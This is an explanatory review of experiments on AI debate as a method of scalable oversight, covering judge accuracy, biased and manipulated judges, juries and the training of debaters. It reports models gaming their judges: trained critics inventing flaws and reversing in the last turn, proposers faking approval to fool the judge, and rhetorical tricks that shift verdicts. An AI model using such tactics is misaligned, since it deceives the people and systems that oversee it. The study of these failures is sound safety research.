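Verdicts after debate were about equally good in all four rows. The gain shrank because the judge did better without debate, and in the last row it was too small to distinguish from chance. The original prompt had told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test, and the smaller judge sometimes responded by inventing faults in correct programs. Part of the 14-point gain therefore came from a prompt that hurt the judge's accuracy in consultancy. But simplifying the prompt doesn't always help, since it made the gpt-oss judge less accurate in most formats.

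### Does the judge check the critique?

For the second condition, a model reviewed samples of the judges' written reasoning and recorded whether the judges had checked anything themselves, such as by tracing a program or building a counterexample. In the three pairings that benefited, judges had done their own checking in at least 88% of their correct verdicts, with or without a critic. The rate fell from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debate in the gpt-oss pairing, and from 67% to 53% in the smaller Qwen pairing.

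Two transcripts on the same problem show the difference. The program had to build a tree of *n* points whose branches had a given total size *s*. It rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge ran through the problem's examples and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the higher minimum, the judge worked through a new case, three points with a total of three, and found that the program built a tree with a total of five.

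In the other, the gpt-oss critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was zero, though it misreported the program's output as 0. The program printed 4, and the right output was 1. The judge wrongly claimed that the program contained a special rule for zero and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Checking only helps if the judge can do it well. Kenton and colleagues found that letting judges reason before giving a verdict either made no difference or reduced accuracy, perhaps because weak judges replaced the debaters' better reasoning with their own. A more accurate verdict also doesn't prove that the judge checked well. In the pairings that benefited, the judge's macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's, which would also happen if the judge mostly copied the critic. Copying works while the critic is reliable, but if the critic learns to mislead, a judge that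 copies it can pass its false claims on to the supervisor.

### How far five pairings can go

Elasky and colleagues describe their two conditions as a hypothesis that fits five pairings. Neither condition held in the two pairings that showed no gain, so the experiment can't show whether either one matters on its own. The three pairings that gained also had the most capable models and included both pairings on logic, so general ability or the type of task could explain some of the pattern. A better test would pair a strong critic with a judge that doesn't check, and a careful judge with a critic that knows no more than the judge does.

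The results for the other two pairings don't rule out a small benefit either, because the experiment was likely to detect only gains of at least about three points for gpt-oss and five for the smaller Qwen models.

In the pairings that benefited, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening, without any rebuttals, reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pairing, the shorter version cost about 2 cents per problem instead of 6, not counting the original solution. Because the critic could agree with the proposer, the experiment mostly shows the value of an independent second opinion, and is a weaker test of whether the honest debater wins when the two have opposing interests.

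The answer key can distort such experiments too. In earlier trials on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw the program alone. Elasky and colleagues traced this to errors in the tasks and tests. One task was to list a series of dates in a range, including both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. A judge who accepted a correct program would therefore have been marked wrong. An automated review flagged faults in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, and the researchers used a different set of tasks for their main experiments.

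Elasky and colleagues recommend that, before relying on debate, supervisors measure whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge on the intended kind of task, and whether the judge checks what the critic says. A supervisor without an answer key for the hardest tasks would have to measure the critic's advantage on easier questions, without knowing whether it holds on the harder ones.

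## How judges are misled

A judge that checks every critique can still be misled if it always misjudges the same claims, as people do when they mistake 91 for a prime. A liar can look for one of those claims and end the debate on it, which wouldn't help if the judge's errors were random. If a liar had 300 false claims to choose from, each with an independent 1% chance of fooling the judge, the liar would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that did.

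*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compared this to finding a bug in the human judge. It also warned that debaters might try to bribe or threaten the judge, which works if the judge believes they can follow through.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports that in 29% of misjudged debates, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held. In 25%, the judge had ended the debate too early, after a single round. Judges can learn to be more patient, but a false intuition is harder to notice because it seems obviously right.

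Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates from their 2024 experiments that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged. Half were logic problems. In 11 of these 12, the judge made a logical error, and often the losing debater had identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. The rest came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. In two others, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question.

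### Beliefs the judge brings to the debate

People often have opinions about a subject before they hear a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against journal articles. In the debates, one copy of GPT-4o argued for each claim and another argued against it over three rounds. Both cited sources, and the judge could question either copy. In the consultancies, a single copy argued for an answer picked at random.

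| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Judges with mainstream views had little advantage at the start, because a sound general belief can mislead someone about a specific claim. For example, someone who trusts masks may reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones.

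Debate helped mostly by keeping judges who were already right from changing their minds. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. When a consultant argued for a wrong answer, only 49% of the judges who had started with the right answer kept it. Debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy therefore depends partly on how often the consultant had to argue for a wrong answer. Debate improved on the judges' own first answers by about 7 points. Among sceptics, its lead over consultancy was small enough to be due to chance.

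The Brier score for judges' confidence was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Even the debate score is only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always saying 50%.

Most of these participants judged several claims, so one debate could have influenced how they judged the next. Carro, Mester and colleagues gave each person only one case in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, covering ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. They asked participants what they believed about the general topic, and arranged for about half to start with a false belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably accept the false claim that US policy in the 1970s supported only exploratory research,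 instead of the true claim that it restricted an existing market.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The debaters did not know what the judge believed. The researchers collected 507 human judgments across all conditions.

After a debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 of 92 judges). After a consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. Debate therefore made judges more accurate, but their final accuracy was not far above chance, since 92 people tossing coins would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

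To test whether people had learned something general, Carro and colleagues asked another group about a related claim that the debate had not covered. For example, a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft might precede a question about whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy on these questions was 58.4%, almost the same as on the debated claims, which the researchers take as a sign that the benefit transfers. The evidence is weak because the confidence interval, 49% to 67%, includes the accuracy expected from guessing. The true difference between the two groups could also be more than 13 points in either direction.

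Judges who were more confident after the debate were somewhat more likely to be right. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the case in groups, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the cutoff to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left just 27.6% of the verdicts. People who were unsure before the debate gained about 4 points more than people who were sure, though this difference could be due to chance.

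### Trusting the model being judged

Judges may also believe that the model they are supervising is usually right. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with a chatbot did better on difficult questions than either people or the chatbot alone. On general-knowledge questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot than people who answered incorrectly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This can raise accuracy without anyone catching the model's errors.

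In a preliminary experiment, a chatbot was right 75% of the time on hard questions with two possible answers. People who could talk to it were right 69% of the time, and people who also read an argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. In the main experiment, 106 people checked a model's answers by researching online over several weeks, half of them with guidance from the model on what to look up. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

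Recchia and colleagues did not test multi-turn debates, but their results suggest that the supervisor should not tell the judge which answer the supervised model prefers. This is possible when two debaters defend assigned answers, but not in a proposer–critic debate, where the judge knows the proposer's answer is the one under examination.

### Model judges and assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 judgments from model judges, most of them weaker than the debaters. In some runs, they asked the judge for its answer before and after the debate. In others, they first told it to hold a general belief about the topic, which was false half the time.

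| Judge | Accuracy without an assigned belief | Accuracy with an assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Debate clearly helped GPT-5.2 when it had no assigned belief, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro when they had one. The other changes in the table could be due to chance. Debate lowered the score of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5% when it had no assigned belief.

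Debate left Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy about the same, but its effect depended on what the model already believed. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the model had a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it had a false one. Hearing both sides made the model hold more firmly to whatever it had been told. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself more often, but its accuracy with a false belief was still only 20.2%.

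Assigned beliefs are an imperfect substitute for real ones. The prompt told the judge to answer authentically from its assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if it heard strong enough reasons. A judge that kept a wrong answer might have been following the first instruction. Judges without an assigned belief already knew most of the facts, so they had little to learn from a debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would explain why model judges gained so much in Khan and colleagues' experiments, where the stories were hidden from them.

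Rahman and colleagues had better results with model judges. Models given the profile and beliefs of a particular kind of person were right 78.5% of the time after debates about COVID-19, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models without a profile. The two studies may differ in how strongly the assigned beliefs overrode the models' existing knowledge. A supervisor can't assume from either study that a model judge will share, or be free of, the biases of the people it replaces.

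### Rhetoric that moves verdicts

A debater can also mislead a judge who has no prior opinion. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, also from October 2026, with four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The models set the scene, made their arguments and gave rebuttals over six turns in total. The judges had not read the story.

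For each story the researchers made one plain debate and 16 in which one side used a technique meant to exploit a bias:

- Anchoring puts certain information early, so that the judge weighs later evidence against it.
- Fallacies include false dilemmas, straw men and hasty generalisations.
- Jargon makes an argument sound more expert without adding substance.
- Verbosity makes an argument longer.

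The side accusing the culprit used the technique in half of these debates and the other side used it in the other half, for 68 debates in total. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for a correct verdict.

On average, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the technique, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. In an otherwise even debate, the side using it would win about 59% of the time. Honest and dishonest debaters could both benefit, so the shift measures how far presentation can move a verdict.

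The separate estimates were 7.1 points for fallacies, 7.2 for jargon, 9.2 for anchoring and 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant on its own, because only a fraction of the participants saw each technique. The study also found no evidence that any technique worked better than another. The verbose version contained an extra supporting reason, so some judges may have responded reasonably to a fuller argument.

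The 8.6-point result comes from manipulations that had already worked on at least one language model. Before recruiting anyone, Liu and colleagues had six models judge every debate. They kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model's verdict moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and they rewrote the rest until they passed. Ordinary jargon or long-windedness might have much less effect.

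The human result isn't circular, since no people took part in the screening. It may understate the danger, because a debater trained to win would select its arguments far more heavily. But the study had no unscreened debates for comparison, so it can't show whether the arguments that fool models are especially good at fooling people. The researchers also told the debaters which techniques to use, so it's unclear whether debaters would discover them in training.

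The experiment also weakened debate's main defence, which is the opponent's reply. When the researchers added a technique to one side, they kept the other side's turns from the plain debate, so the opponent could not point out a new fallacy or explain the jargon. Doing so might have helped, since the 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, participants were asked which side was manipulated after they gave their verdicts, and people may be quicker to see bias in a side they have already rejected.

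Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The speaking order was fixed within each story, so the gap could also be because two of the four stories were easier. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave explanations. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that makes them assess the evidence, the logic and the replies before deciding, but they did not test one.

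### Designing for errors nobody can locate

*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision, along with contested values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to verify the work. Debate was mainly meant to address the lack of expertise, and it can make bias more harmful because the debaters help choose the claim that the judge finally decides. Carro and colleagues report that a second analysis from 2026, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, found that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win by influencing that choice.

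The theorems behind debate can cope with random errors by asking enough people. In 2025, Irving, by then at the UK's AI Security Institute, considered what to do about systematic ones in UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of questions, but that nobody knows which. It then lets the critic play the part of those errors:

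1. The critic picks a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction *ε* of all questions, counting common questions more heavily than rare ones.
2. If the debate puts one of these questions to the judge, the critic can replace the judge's answer with any other.
3. The proposer has to win anyway.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win exactly when it has an argument that survives errors on any such set of questions. In the earlier example, six of nine trials favour a drug. The claim that most trials favour it survives if the critic can replace one answer, but fails if the critic can replace two. The rule therefore rejects some true claims so that it never relies on a judgment that might be one of the bad ones.

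It is hard to decide which questions the error rate *ε* should be measured on. People might judge 99% of everyday questions correctly and still be wrong about every one of the strange questions that trained debaters steer them towards, which hardly ever come up otherwise. A supervisor can avoid this problem by measuring errors on the questions that trained debaters actually ask, but usually has no answer key to check those judgments against.

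Readers raised this problem in the comments. The reply suggested estimating *ε* by having larger and more expert teams spend longer on a sample of questions. It also suggested raising *ε* until the system could no longer do useful work, then lowering it slightly. The reply conceded that this second method, which sets the safety margin by what still lets the system do useful work, "isn't amazing".

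Another commenter pointed out that a critic who knows the topic in advance could replace every answer that bears on it. For example, all the judgments relevant to one rare disease might make up far less than 1% of the questions people face. If the critic replaced them, no claim that depended on those judgments could win, however good the evidence.

The critic's set of questions would also be too long to write down. UK AISI proposes copying the critic at the start of the debate and asking the copy whether it would reject each question. The supervisor can test the copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. But the copy would have to work out its whole strategy in advance, which could be very hard, and the proposal has no firm solution to this.

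### Juries and votes

A simpler remedy is to ask more judges. The Alignment Project, an international research fund, wanted researchers to test ideas including pooled ratings, confidence weighting and discussion between judges. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris proposes debate-by-jury as a partial remedy for systematic error, but warns that a jury can amplify a bias its members share.

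The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet worked out the arithmetic behind this warning. The table shows how often a majority is right if jurors decide independently.

| Chance that each juror is right | One juror | Three jurors | Seven jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 87% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 29% |

Larger juries do better on questions that most people get right and worse on questions that fool most people. If all jurors think alike, they vote the same way and the size of the jury makes no difference. A dishonest debater would look for questions like those in the bottom row.

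Carro and colleagues calculated jury votes from human judges' existing individual answers, without running new juries. Under a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after. When more confident jurors' votes counted for more, so that one confident juror could outvote two doubtful ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These were the best results for any human condition, but most of the improvement came from the debate. Individual judges in the same pool were right 61.3% of the time after debate, so the simple vote added about one point and the weighted vote about four.

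Discussing the case did not make people more accurate. Groups of two to four were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% of the time after discussing it for three to ten minutes. When people instead discussed the case with two language models, one arguing for each claim, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but this increase could be due to chance.

Model juries gained even less. Most were three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs. A majority of one held the true belief in half of these juries and the false belief in the other half. A vote would therefore be right about half the time unless the debate changed some jurors' beliefs, and with this model it rarely changed them in the right direction. Voting accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8% with three copies and ended at 56.3% with seven. Seven copies were not clearly better than three because the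 additional copies had the same knowledge and nearly the same split of beliefs.

Discussion then pushed the copies towards the answer most of them already held. In juries of three, minority members changed their answers 25.1% of the time and majority members 8.2%. When the jury had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In juries of seven, minority members gave up a right answer more often (16.5%) than a wrong one (8.6%).

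In mixed juries, drawn from five models with different personal profiles, minority members gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed juries of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of juries made up of seven copies of the same model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Carro and colleagues varied the models and the profiles together, so either could be responsible for the difference. They also did not test simple voting with mixed juries, which would have shown whether discussion was necessary.

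A mixed jury is more likely to include a judge that fails in an unusual way. *RoPoLL* proves that a single corrupted judge can bias an ordinary average of model judges' scores without limit. It proposes a more robust average that works with up to half the jury corrupted. This protects a supervisor from a few bad judges, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the jury shares.

Nobody in these experiments was trying to find such a mistake. The researchers wrote the claims in advance and assigned each debater one to defend. A better test would let the dishonest debater choose its claim after practising against the jury, then compare a mixed jury with a jury of copies of one model.

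## What happens when models are trained to win debates

Most experiments so far have used debaters that were not trained to win. Training is a harder test because it reinforces whatever wins debates, whether that is finding real errors or fooling the judge. It can also find rarer tricks than best-of-N sampling. If a model uses a trick in one of every 1,000 outputs, a pool of 50 outputs has about a 5% chance of containing it. A training run of 50,000 debates would contain it about 50 times even at that rate, and each win would make the model use it more often.

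Training can separately affect how often the proposer's answers are right, how honest the critic is, and how reliable the judge's verdicts are. Kenton and colleagues care mainly about the proposer's answers. They plan to use the trained proposer without a debate, so they would count the method as a success even if the critic lied. A supervisor who wants to keep using debate after training also needs an honest critic or a judge who can tell when the critic is lying.

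### One training step

In the version that Kenton and colleagues used, a training step for a two-turn debate works like this:

1. The trainer picks a question and chooses at random whether to train the proposer's turn or the critic's.
2. If it is the critic's turn, the model first writes one solution, which stays fixed.
3. The model writes several versions of the chosen turn, and each version leads to its own finished debate.
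4. The judge votes eight times on each debate. The proposer earns its share of the votes, *r*, and the critic earns 1 − *r*.
5. The trainer updates the model so that it becomes more likely to write the versions that earned more.

One model plays both roles under different prompts, so training the critic also changes the proposer. The judge stays the same throughout.

A common way to do the update is to compare each version's reward with the average for its group. With *n* versions, version *i* gets the score

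$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

and training makes versions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Suppose four solutions to a question win 8, 6, 2 and 0 of the eight votes. Their rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so their scores are 0.5, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.5.

Suppose the model writes four critiques of a single solution, and the proposer wins 7, 5, 5 and 3 votes against them. The critic's rewards are 0.125, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.625, and only the last critique gets a positive score. Training favours that critique whether it exposed an error or invented one, because the calculation doesn't use the correct answer.

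### Early training with assigned answers

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't see. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had trained on people's earlier verdicts.

At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The researchers played out the debate after each one to estimate how confident the judge would end up in that side. If the two estimates were *r*₀ and *r*₁, training aimed to make the model prefer the first speech with probability

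$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-7(r_0 - r_1)}}$$

If one speech led to 70% confidence and the other to 50%, the target was 80%. The usual version of this method, direct preference optimisation, records only which speech was better, so it treats narrow and decisive wins alike.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant raised the share of verdicts in its favour from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

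The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before training, while 98% of the quoted material in the trained consultant's second speech was repeated from its first. Arnesen, Rein and Michael also used a second judge, GPT-4o, which had played no part in training. Win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned to exploit the judge used in training.

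The gain probably came more from better evidence than from better replies, since the judge did equally well after one-turn debates in which neither side could reply. The researchers assigned the answers the models argued for, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

An earlier attempt was less encouraging. Radhakrishnan trained versions of Claude 2 to debate the same kind of question (*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, 2023). The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but Radhakrishnan was also training the judge on correct answers, and stronger debaters did not clearly lead to better verdicts.

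### A critic that learned to attack right answers

Wells and colleagues (2026) let the proposer choose its own answer. They used the harder problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct in both roles. The judge was either the weaker Llama 3.1 8B or a copy of the Qwen model without this training.

The researchers compared a debate consisting of a solution and a critique with a longer one that added a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic. They also trained a proposer alone in two ways. In consultancy, the reward was the judge's verdict, which they expected to set a floor. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward came from the true answers, which they expected to set a ceiling.

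The proposer's accuracy on unseen problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate methods ended between the floor and the ceiling. With the Qwen judge, all four methods gave similar results, probably because that judge was almost always right at the start of training.

Meanwhile, the critic learned to argue against nearly every solution. It repeatedly called sound solutions incomplete, in emotive language that persuaded the weak judge. The Llama judge's accuracy in the four-turn debate fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it was rejecting correct answers. The same happened more slowly with the Qwen judge.

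In the four-turn debate, the critic also learned to agree at first that the solution seemed correct, which gave the proposer nothing to rebut. It then declared the solution wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The critic could use this trick because it spoke last. It was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution, so it had no incentive to be honest about a correct one. Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides make their final statements simultaneously, or penalising the critic heavily if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. Simultaneous statements would remove the advantage of speaking last but leave the critic's incentive unchanged. The penalty addresses that incentive, but it requires someone to decide which critiques are spurious, which the judge had just done badly.

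These results come from one run of each method. Wells and colleagues also spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, which may have helped debate look better.

### How answers can improve while verdicts get worse

The proposer kept improving even as the judge rejected more and more right answers, because training compares answers to the same question. The proposer can improve as long as right answers earn more reward on average than wrong ones. In this invented example, 80% of the proposer's answers are right, and the critic learns to make the judge much harsher.

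| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the judge accepts | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 40% | 5% |
| Share of verdicts that are right | 84% | 43% |
| Extra reward for a right answer | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| MCC | 0.50 | 0.23 |

By the end, the verdicts are right less often than coin tosses would be. Right answers still get more reward than wrong ones, so training pushes the proposer towards them, but half as strongly. If the critic won every debate, all answers would get a reward of 0 and the proposer would learn nothing.

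The late verdicts in this example might be acceptable to a supervisor who only wants a better proposer, but they would be useless for deciding which answers to trust, because the judge would reject 70% of the correct answers.

### Training against a weaker Gemini judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a larger experiment with harder problems, like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below this level and soon passed it.

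They compared three protocols: a proposer alone (the RLAIF baseline), a solution followed by a critique (the two-turn debate), and a solution followed by a critique and a rebuttal. They also trained a proposer on the true answers for comparison. The main results are for the two-turn debate.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| RLAIF, proposer alone | 72.6% |
| Debate with one critique | 74.7% |
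| RLVR, using true answers | 77.3% |

To put the gain in proportion, Kenton and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR debate had closed. Using the unrounded figures,

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

The percentage makes a gain of about two points sound large, and small errors change it a lot. If debate's true peak were one point lower, the share would fall to 24%. The RLVR figure also comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but note that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also picked the best point in each run, and a run that stays near its peak has more chances to produce a lucky high score.

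The results after the peak matter more, because a supervisor without an answer key couldn't have known when to stop training the baseline to get its peak accuracy of 72.6%. In the baseline, accuracy and the judge's MCC both fell after the peak. Under debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, and the MCC remained stable for much longer.

Some of this stability could come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, so the proposer had less chance to learn to fool the judge. A baseline run at the same slow rate would show how much this mattered. Slow learning probably isn't the whole explanation, because debate reached a higher peak. When proposers and critics from different stages of training debated each other, neither role improved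 consistently in the later stages, which suggests that learning had mostly levelled off.

### What the judge accepted and rejected

One of the baseline's wrong answers shows how the judge could be fooled. In the problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile in order, at various times, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The problem is to find how many typing orders are possible after lunch.

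The proposer reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might be left, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible sets, and assumed that letter 9 always came next. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it might arrive after some of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and the correct answer is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704$$

The proposer padded its solution with made-up approval from the judge and from a critic that took no part in this protocol, and added "Confident. I'm right." The judge repeated the solution's steps and accepted the answer. During baseline training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

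In one debate, the proposer gave the minimum of an algebraic expression as about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. The critic pointed out that no permitted numbers could produce the proposer's value, because a cubic equation that needed three positive solutions had only one real solution for that value. The judge checked this and rejected the answer without finding the right one, which is how debate is meant to work. In another debate, the critic invented a contradiction in a correct solution to a geometric sequence problem, and the judge checked the algebra and dismissed the objection.

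Although the experiment produced better answers and a fairly reliable judge, the critic became less honest during training. Early on, it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It pointed out genuine gaps in the reasoning, but also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. According to Kenton and colleagues, it also used bold type and capitals and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws.

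### Limiting what the critic can write

This balance depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments, as people sometimes do. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the players.

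The main experiments limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. The limit did not apply to the critic's private reasoning or to the proposer's solution. All three limits gave similar training curves and peak accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

A short limit can also make a critic lose even when it has found a subtle error, because some errors take more than 150 words to explain. The right length depends on the judge, and a supervisor without an answer key would find it hard to tell whether a limit was too loose or too tight.

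Kenton and colleagues tested whether an instruction could keep the critic honest. In one prompt, they told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm right solutions. In another, they told it to make the strongest case against every solution and never suggest that one was right. After training, critics behaved the same way under both prompts because the reward was the same. A rule requiring new reasoning in every turn would probably fail too if it appeared only in the prompt. The word limit worked because the critic lost reward for breaking it.

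Other attempts to limit judge hacking failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to pick the better one led to faster hacking than the baseline. Making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell quickly. Debates that allowed draws and debates with a critic that wasn't learning did no better than the baseline.

The failure of a fixed critic seems to conflict with Gould and colleagues' best-of-N results, in which ordinary critiques worked about as well as optimised ones. A likely reason for the difference is that a trained proposer can learn which errors a fixed critic tends to miss and repeat them on later questions.

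### When a rebuttal helps

Kenton and colleagues tested how debate works with a less capable judge by turning off the judge's reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then rarely solve a problem by itself and had to rely more on the debaters.

Both the judge's MCC and the proposer's accuracy were lowest in the baseline, higher with one critique, and highest with a critique followed by a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a single critique. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal, because one critique already kept the verdicts reliable.

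The rebuttal added a turn and gave the proposer the last word. In both of Wells and colleagues' debates, the critic spoke last. To separate the effect of the added turn from the effect of who speaks last, researchers could compare the three-turn debate with a four-turn one that ends with the critic.

The results improved even though the debaters did not behave better. In the two-turn debates, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question. Adding the rebuttal led the proposer to write in capitals and accuse the critic. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics, perhaps because it had two conflicting accounts to compare.

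### Debaters told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether training would correct debaters that started out trying to mislead the judge. They told the proposer to hide a subtle mistake and give a convincing wrong answer. At first it often obeyed, though not always skilfully. It wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" in one solution.

The proposer's accuracy started much lower than usual but recovered to a similar peak, both with and without a critic. In the baseline with the weakened judge, the proposer took about 20% of the training steps to learn to ignore the prompt, and then began to fool the judge. The researchers suspect that solving a problem correctly was an easier way to win than hiding a mistake in the solution.

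They also told the critic to make the judge reach the wrong verdict, again using the weakened judge. Training still brought the proposer to about the same peak accuracy, because wrong answers tended to lose. But inventing errors tended to win, because the judge believed them, so the critic kept doing it and the verdicts were worse.

A prompt is a mild test, since a model can learn to ignore it. Brown, Kirch and colleagues used a set-up similar to that of Wells and colleagues and found that longer debates slowed the recovery of accuracy in models instructed to underperform.

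### Why the two 2026 studies reached different conclusions

Wells and colleagues emphasise that the critic increasingly fools the judge, while Kenton and colleagues emphasise that debate reduces reward hacking. Their experiments differed in several ways that could explain the difference in emphasis.

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
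| Weaker judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | MATH, which the model could mostly solve already | Harder problems, about a third unsolved at the start |
| Limit on critiques | 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, or proposer if there was a rebuttal |
| Proposer's accuracy | Rose | Rose, then stayed near its peak |
| Critic's behaviour | Spurious attacks and late reversals | Real objections mixed with quibbles and bluster |
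| Judge's reliability | Fell as it rejected more right answers | Mostly stable with the normal judge |

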